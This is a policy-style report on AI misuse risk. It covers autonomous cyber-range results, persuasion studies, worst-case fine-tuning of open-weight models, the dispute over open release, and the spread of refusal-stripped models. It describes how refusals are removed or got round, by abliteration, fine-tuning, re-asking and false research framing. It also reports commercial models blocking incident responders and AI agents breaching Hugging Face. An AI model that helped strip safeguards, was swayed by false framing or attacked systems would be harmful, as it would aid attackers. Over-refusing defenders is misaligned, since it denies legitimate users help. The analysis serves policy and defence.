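Models can carry out much of a cyber attack themselves, so researchers often measure what a model can do without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks.

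AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. A model has to find each weakness, use it and keep track of what it has learned, because failing at one step can block later ones.

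AISI later built a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route for the model to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
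| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the Zero Energy run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The table leaves out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short.

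AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

These tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one common Windows protection was off, and no human defenders were watching. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. However, AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with larger budgets or better tools (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

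Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges in one suite and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

### From a model's ability to an attacker's uplift

None of the range results measures how much a model helps a human attacker, and AISI did not test this for the Astra models. A skilled criminal might gain mostly speed, while someone with little skill could gain much more, because the model does work as well as giving advice. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, and an attacker loses little from a failed attempt unless someone notices it.

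The ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. A real attacker still has to get in and avoid detection, and a criminal also has to turn the access into money. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautions that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own.

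Many criminals could use this kind of help once it is available without monitoring. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that these models trail the best ones by four to six months. The Decoder reports a gap of about seven months on The Last Ones, though AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

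### What refusals cost defenders

In computer security, attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. Both want to find weaknesses in a program, and both may want working code that exploits them, whether to break in or to test a repair. AISI staff used several leading models to search AISI's own research platform for weaknesses, and in two weeks they found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

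A model that can't tell attackers from defenders may refuse to help defenders. This happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably done it. To analyse the more than 17,000 actions the agents had taken, Hugging Face needed to give a model large amounts of real attack code. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the requests because their guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

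A model can turn away many more defenders than attackers even if it refuses attackers at a much higher rate. Suppose it gets 10,000 requests for help with attack code, 100 from attackers and 9,900 from defenders. If it refuses 90 per cent of the attackers and 20 per cent of the defenders, it turns away 90 attackers and 1,980 defenders, or 22 defenders for every attacker. A provider might accept that for a tool that can take over a network, but the defenders would look for another model, as Hugging Face did.

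More durable refusals would make this problem worse unless they were also more precise. If GLM-5.2 had refused as the commercial models did, and Hugging Face could not have removed the refusals in time, its investigators would have worked much more slowly. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* quotes the company advising other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

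Providers can separate attackers from defenders better than a model on a private machine can, because they can check who someone is and where they work. The model can judge a user only from the conversation, where an attacker can claim to be a defender. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give their most capable cyber models to users they have vetted.

### How well organisations can adapt to cyber attacks

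Organisations can adapt to many cyber attacks. Haigh advises them to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, keep tested backups, expose less to the internet, and take offline any old system they can't monitor. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new, which suggests that many organisations have known what to do for years without doing it.

Defenders will also have to keep up with the models. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Few organisations replace old systems that fast. Some damage also can't be undone, because restoring files from a backup doesn't make stolen records private again.

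### Experiments on persuasion

Models have a clearer measured advantage over people in persuasion than in biology. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or a model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of people who had chatted with a model about something unrelated.

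The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a large persuasion tournament, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research on average and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

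| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the models wrote 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

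The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is stronger evidence than a change in a rating, because the participants gave up money.

The experiments still differ from real manipulation. The participants had agreed to hold a conversation, whereas a fraudster has to find people who will reply. Most of the experiments measured opinions just after a conversation, and opinions can drift back. A model may help a misuser most through scale, since one operator could use it to hold thousands of conversations at once.

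### What makes models persuasive

Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests that this ability would be hard to keep from people who have only small models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Post-training aimed at persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting methods increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both seemed to matter more than making the model larger or tailoring its messages to the individual.

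Anyone with an open-weight model can choose its prompts and train it further. If prompting and training affect persuasiveness more than model size does, a small open model could be made persuasive, and limiting the release of the largest models would do little to prevent that. An attacker can also start with a model that doesn't refuse, because ordinary models already write persuasive text on request.

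The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A durable habit of truthfulness might therefore limit some manipulation even when a model doesn't refuse. It would probably limit manipulation more than refusals would, because a model can check whether it believes a claim more easily than it can judge a stranger's motives. But an attacker could give the model false information presented as true, or select only the true facts that support one side.

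### Why the same message can be honest or manipulative

Suppose a charity asks people to give £20 to families who lost their homes in a flood. Its message describes one family, explains what £20 would buy and asks for a reply that day. A criminal could commit fraud by sending the same message, word for word, and keeping the money.

Much political writing can be used honestly or deceptively without changing the text. A campaigner might send an argument for lower taxes under her own name, while someone else might send it from 5,000 fake accounts to create a false impression of public support. A model that writes the argument once cannot determine how many people will appear to have written it.

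Some requests reveal a harmful purpose, for example when a user asks for a false quotation or a message that exploits a particular person's grief. A model can refuse these, but the user can usually leave out the revealing part. A model that refused to write any message that might deceive someone would also have to refuse requests from charities, political parties and shops.

Society has some ways to adapt to AI persuasion. Opponents can use the same models to answer a misleading campaign, and websites could limit how much text an account posts and how quickly. Limits of this kind removed the AI's lead over human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. The lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue. But elections are hard to rerun, so the effects of a misleading campaign can be harder to undo than the loss of a fraud victim's money, which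 a bank can sometimes recover.

### Comparing the three domains

| | Biology | Cyber attack | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured uplift | About 1.4 times for novices with mid-2025 models, possibly none | Not measured for people, but models complete simulated attacks alone | Over three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations |
| What else the attacker needs | Materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a way to spread the agent | A way into the network and a way to avoid detection | An audience |
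| Whether harmful requests look different | Sometimes for the whole project, seldom for single steps | Seldom | Very seldom |
| How many actors could use the help | Few | Many | Almost anyone |
| Whether society can repair or adapt | Poorly in an epidemic | Partly, with repairs and backups | Partly, with answers and limits on accounts |

On this evidence, reliable refusal would matter most in biology, then in cyber attack, and least in persuasion. Biology ranks first, although it has the smallest measured uplift, because a single success could do great and lasting harm and because models can recognise at least some of the harmful requests.

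The formula from the start of the section shows how much this ranking depends on the size of the worst outcome. Suppose 20 people would try a biological attack with a model's help. If the trial's estimate of 1.32 is right, that help would raise each person's chance of finishing the laboratory work by about two percentage points. If the rest of the attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, Δp is about 0.0002. Refusing half of the requests would then prevent 20 × 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.002 successful attacks.

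Suppose 10,000 people try to use a model to break into networks, the model raises each person's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and it refuses a fifth of their requests. Refusals then prevent 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 200 break-ins. Refusals prevent more harm in biology only if one biological attack does more than 100,000 times as much harm as one break-in. If an average break-in costs $1 million, the biological attack would have to cost more than $100 billion. A pandemic could easily cost more than that, but a small outbreak would not. All these figures are invented except the trial's estimate, and changing any of them tenfold changes the answer tenfold.

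Cyber attack ranks second partly because refusals also block defenders, an effect the calculation does not include. In persuasion, harmful requests would rarely be identifiable, and a misuser could turn to almost any other model.

Filtering works better in biology than in cyber security, so it is a stronger alternative to durable values in biology. If someone found a way to make models reliably refuse attackers but not defenders, those refusals might therefore add more protection in cyber security than in biology.

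The ranking could also change if a new laboratory trial found that 2026 models still gave novices and trained biologists no clear uplift, because the case for putting biology first would then rest almost entirely on company assessments. Cyber attack would move to first place if open models could take over well-defended networks and people used them to cause lasting harm, for example by disabling hospitals or power supplies faster than defenders could respond. Persuasion would move up if experiments found large changes in belief that lasted for months outside a study, and if models could distinguish manipulation from honest argument well enough to refuse to manipulate.

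## Tests of open models around their release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model's weights before anyone has had a chance to misuse them, and they can't take the weights back afterwards. They have usually judged the danger by how often the finished model refuses harmful requests. But fine-tuning can remove refusals cheaply, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave once an attacker had modified it.

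In a worst-case test, the developer attacks its own model before deciding whether to release it. Its staff remove the model's refusals, train the altered copy to be as good as possible at dangerous work, and measure what it can do. The developer then bases its decision on those results. Because the developer assumes from the start that the model's values can be removed, they count in the model's favour only if they survive the attack.

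### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues ran such a test at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, and described it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They studied the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters.

They imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised training examples and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent on removing refusals from Llama 2. Removing refusals was again the easy part. An extra round of reinforcement learning brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, and the model could keep its scores on tests of general ability.

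For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. They also trained it to spot mistakes in laboratory procedures, because that was where it was furthest behind human experts. They note that a novice probably couldn't have put together some of this training material.

OpenAI compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a helpful-only version of its o3 model. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

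| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is seldom written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

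Before the training, gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. Afterwards it scored higher than the human experts, who got roughly 20 per cent, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, in which the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

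Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for cyber attack using 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

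They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological help available from open models but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI considered this when it decided to publish.

The comparison had a known bias. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same training or tools as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. With equal treatment, gpt-oss would probably have seemed to add even less to what was already available, but the other models would have looked more dangerous.

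A better-equipped attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The training sets were fairly small and the tools basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, although SecureBio's involvement gives the biology results some independent support.

When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

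Worst-case tests would also give developers fair credit for durable values. If a model still refused after its developer had spent a million dollars trying to change it, the developer could publish that result and reasonably count the values as protection. The refusals in gpt-oss fell far short of passing such a test.

### How small steps add up

OpenAI's conclusion rested largely on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. This is a sensible measure for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents very little if attackers can already download an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues think the approach helps settle arguments about open-weight models, but say that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

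The trouble comes when developers use it again and again. Let c₀ be the ability of the best open model today, and c₁, c₂ and so on the abilities of later ones, each better than the last. The increases add up to the whole distance travelled:

(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁) = cₙ − c₀

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, 70 would be seriously dangerous, and developers agree that no release may add more than 5 points. If each new model adds 4, the eighth scores 72, even though every developer has followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

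The result also depends on which models count as already available. OpenAI counted o3, which it offered only as a service, and used the helpful-only version to represent what an attacker might get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting up a harmful task. But a real attacker would have had to do this on OpenAI's servers, where the company could notice and close the account. An open model that is no more capable than a monitored one can therefore still add to the danger.

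Models with the same test score can differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues mention that one might be easier to run or fine-tune than another. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison made at release can't establish how much harm will follow, partly because people may fine-tune the model later. They recommend deciding in advance what would trigger a repeat evaluation. Repeating the evaluation could warn defenders, but by then nobody could withdraw the model.

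### The evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint test of the model's cyber abilities.

In a preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran Kimi K3 ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack once, while the best models had completed it six or seven times in ten attempts. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

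They also tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32 per cent overall but never ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 is well behind the best models offered only as a service, but it was a considerable advance on what attackers could already download. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had reached only step 11 on average and scored 24 per cent on the browser flaws.

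Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations during the tests. The institutes had switched off the protections around the US models to measure their full ability, but they report no fine-tuning of Kimi K3. An attacker would therefore hardly need to remove its safeguards to use it for these tasks. Making its existing values more durable would have achieved little, because they did not lead it to refuse.

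The figures may also understate what an attacker could get from the model, since further training might improve it. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based its overall cyber score on the browser flaws alone.

Moonshot published the weights. TechInformed reports that the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Some large businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but these commercial conditions don't apply to internal use. The conditions would do little to stop a criminal group with its own hardware.

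### How far open models trail

In July 2026, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also estimated that defenders have 4 to 7 months before open-weight models match the cyber abilities of today's best service-only models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate comes from tests of two open-weight models. AISI gave each model 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts per task, and also ran both models on The Last Ones. It then looked for earlier service-only models with similar results.

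| Open-weight model | Test | Closest service-only model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was further behind on the long task. AISI can't tell whether models get stuck on that task because they lack cyber skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

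When models are improving quickly, even a short gap can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind the leader could reliably complete tasks about a third to a little over half as long. The gap may also change. The 4-to-7-month estimate covers open models that had caught up with systems from late 2025 and early 2026, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict how soon any open model will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

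The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can tolerate failure might prefer many attempts with a weaker model. Safeguards were a minor obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

### Capability limits as a policy

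If values come off easily, a developer can choose to publish only models that would not be very dangerous without them. Under such a policy, it runs a worst-case test and publishes the weights if

ability after harmful fine-tuning + safety margin < danger threshold

The margin accounts for better tools and training methods that attackers may find after release. A developer whose model fails the test can keep it on its own servers or delay releasing it until society is better prepared.

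gpt-oss passed by this standard, with a wider margin in cyber attack than in biology. It did about as well as o3 in SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as having reached the High threshold in biology in July 2025. If the lag of 3 to 12 months that Bengio and colleagues estimate applies to biology, open models would have reached a similar level between October 2025 and July 2026. This is only an extrapolation, since AISI measured the gap for cyber tasks alone. OpenAI's threshold also describes a level of concern that other developers may not share.

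Capability limits don't depend on an attacker leaving the model unchanged, which is their main advantage over durable values. The attacker has to add the missing ability instead of exposing one that is already there. OpenAI's cyber results suggest that adding an ability can be hard even with excellent equipment, because general weaknesses held gpt-oss back and specialised training did little to fix them.

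Under this protection, legitimate users lose access to the most useful open models. The threshold is also hard to set because it relies on a test score to estimate real-world harm. As with durable values, one developer's limit achieves little if a competitor publishes a comparable model.

Partial release might be a compromise between publishing a model and withholding it. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which users run part of a network while the developer keeps the rest on its servers, which would allow some monitoring before full publication. However, users would face delays, and researchers don't yet know how easily someone could reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

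Capability limits also become more restrictive as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. Developers would then need new safeguards to keep publishing them, and one that Wallace and colleagues suggest is tamper-resistant training. Durable values would therefore be most useful just above the threshold, where they might make it reasonable to publish a model that would otherwise have to stay private. But so far the defences have not held up well enough in outside tests to justify publishing such a model.

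### The dispute over open release

Kimi K3 also set off a political argument in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese companies. The administration objected to distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, and suspected Chinese developers of doing this with American models.

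On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter against restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270, including Google and OpenAI. Two days before the letter, however, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

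Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and public institutions use advanced AI without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that models offered only as a service can also suffer breaches and misuse, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

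Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

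Amodei agreed with the letter about access and competition but rejected two of its claims about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to service-only models, and many of the signatories sell chips, computing or products built on open models. The letter is most convincing on cyber attacks, where Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate a break-in after commercial models had refused. More defenders with better models can't do much to speed up vaccine manufacture, so Amodei's worry is most convincing on biology.

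The two sides also disagree about when to act. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but according to the letter itself, developers can't control weights once they are published. That is a strong argument for testing the most capable models before release. Others in Washington also supported testing. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner had called the week before for mandatory testing of cutting-edge models.

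Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. His proposal doesn't specify whether testers should fine-tune a model first. If they tested open models only as released, some would look safer than they are because of refusals that users could later remove. Worst-case tests that include fine-tuning would avoid that mistake but could take much longer, and Kimi K3's weights were due within eleven days of its launch.

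## Records of stripped open models in circulation and use

Stripped models are easy to find online, and a few people have talked openly about using them for harm. Establishing how many have done so is much harder, because a model running on someone's own computer leaves no record with its developer.

### Counting models and downloads

By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July. That figure covers models tagged with any of several words for missing safeguards, so comparing it with the May figure doesn't measure growth. Neither source says who counted the models.

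Such totals depend heavily on what the searcher includes. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories (sets of model files) in its search for stripped models, more than either of the later totals. One stripped model can also appear several times, because people repackage it in compressed versions for home computers.

The best-known download figure comes from Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that he told the Financial Times people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both numbers are his own claims. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, also writes of thousands of altered models and millions of downloads. Weidmann wrote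 the tool and Orr's company, Alice, sells AI security, so both have reasons to favor large numbers.

Weidmann's figures give an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, but nobody knows how many people that represents. An enthusiast may download a dozen models and use none of them, and a program may fetch the same files every time it starts. Downloads can also understate the number of users, since one person can download a model once and offer it to thousands of others.

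A download also doesn't show what the model will be used for. WXXI News reports that some people use stripped models to generate pornography, security researchers use them in their work, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

Some people alter a model's values for reasons unconnected with harm. Nous Research, an American laboratory, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to stop it repeating Chinese government positions. In the laboratory's own test, propaganda fell from 22 to 1 per cent of answers after fine-tuning on about 52.8 million tokens, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. Nous Research concluded that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away". An earlier Qwen model had become more slanted when someone removed only its refusals. The slant seems to persist when refusals are removed but not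 when training targets the slant itself, which suggests that a model's broad character may not outlast a deliberate attempt to change it.

The download figures are better evidence of how easily people can get a stripped model. Making one has also become easier. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues needed some knowledge of machine learning and up to $200 to strip a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In 2026, the Financial Times stripped Llama 3.3, a model of the same size, in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Weidmann said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Lack of skill was supposed to be the main barrier for an unskilled lone attacker, but it no longer prevents one from removing a model's ordinary refusals.

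### A hosted service and a platform's rules

The largest open models don't fit on a home computer, which has kept stripped versions of them away from most people. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, a start-up in Palo Alto launched a stripped model in September 2026 based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the month before. The start-up hosts its models, so customers can use them through a web browser instead of running them on their own computers.

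Abliteration.ai's co-founder told TechCrunch that he wanted to help defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can add their own safeguards, and that the company was working on ways to prevent violence but did not yet have robust identity checks. The service lets customers without hardware or skill use a stripped model for the price of a subscription. But the provider could keep records and close accounts, so an attacker who fears detection would still be safer with a private copy.

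Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. Stokel-Walker reports that the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, and that in separate tests it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a stripped model isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In early October, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found that another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available, along with several models that other people advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not respond when he asked why it had removed only one.

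A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply to weights, because an uploader can delete the stated purpose from the description and post the same file again. A ban on all stripped models would be simpler to enforce but would also cover the ones that security researchers use. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves but sees a difference between that and distributing stripped models on a mass scale. Removing the most prominent copies would probably stop some casual users, but it would do little to stop anyone who knows where else to look. Weidmann told NPR that he is preparing to keep his tool available if platforms start taking stripped models down.

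People who download these models also risk getting malware. A security researcher scanned more than 3 million Hugging Face repositories and found malware in five uncensored models, according to the Japanese technology site Gigazine. One uploader's files could steal saved passwords. Five is a tiny share of the thousands available, so malware adds little risk to using a shared copy, at least for now.

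### The counter-terrorism benchmark

An attacker needs a stripped model only if ordinary ones refuse. In July 2026, the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark measuring how often ordinary models refuse (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests based on real terrorist activity.

The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable help that a web search would not easily find.

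Two of the 27 models were stripped ones that anyone could download, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, each figure is based on about 90 responses, so the two differ by about ten answers. Compliance doesn't show that the answers were correct.

Ordinary models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm, and with 42 per cent when the testers changed the purpose to research but kept the technical content the same. Refusals fell from 83 to 58 per 100 requests, so about 30 per cent of the original refusals depended on the user admitting a harmful purpose.

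Making such refusals durable would not help much. Tamper-resistant training could in principle keep them in the weights through any amount of fine-tuning, but an attacker could still get past them with one false sentence. Lying is therefore a fifth route to harmful help in the cost argument, and for these requests it is easier than stripping the model or finding a stripped copy.

A developer could train the model to ignore stated purposes and judge a request by its content alone. The model would then either refuse both a real researcher and a terrorist or help both. Refusing both may be acceptable for a narrow class of very dangerous material that few people have a good reason to ask about, but for most of the subjects in the benchmark it would turn away many legitimate users.

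The results also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Durable training would preserve these gaps too. Not all developers test for them. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the system cards (published safety reports) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention extremism without defining it, and that the one for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language.

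Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because the testers asked each question once, in English, and covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. A persistent user would probably get more out of the models. But the graders judged only the text, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that the quality of the text can differ greatly from what a person manages to do with it. The organisation also campaigns for stronger safeguards, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

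### Plots and attacks on record

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents. By July 2026, it had listed over 30 publicly known cases of terrorism, extremist violence or mass killing in which someone had turned to AI for practical help. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

The published totals do not separate stripped models from ordinary ones, so they can't show that stripping played a part in any of these cases. Even when a death is linked to an AI, it might have happened without the AI, because the attacker might have found the same information elsewhere.

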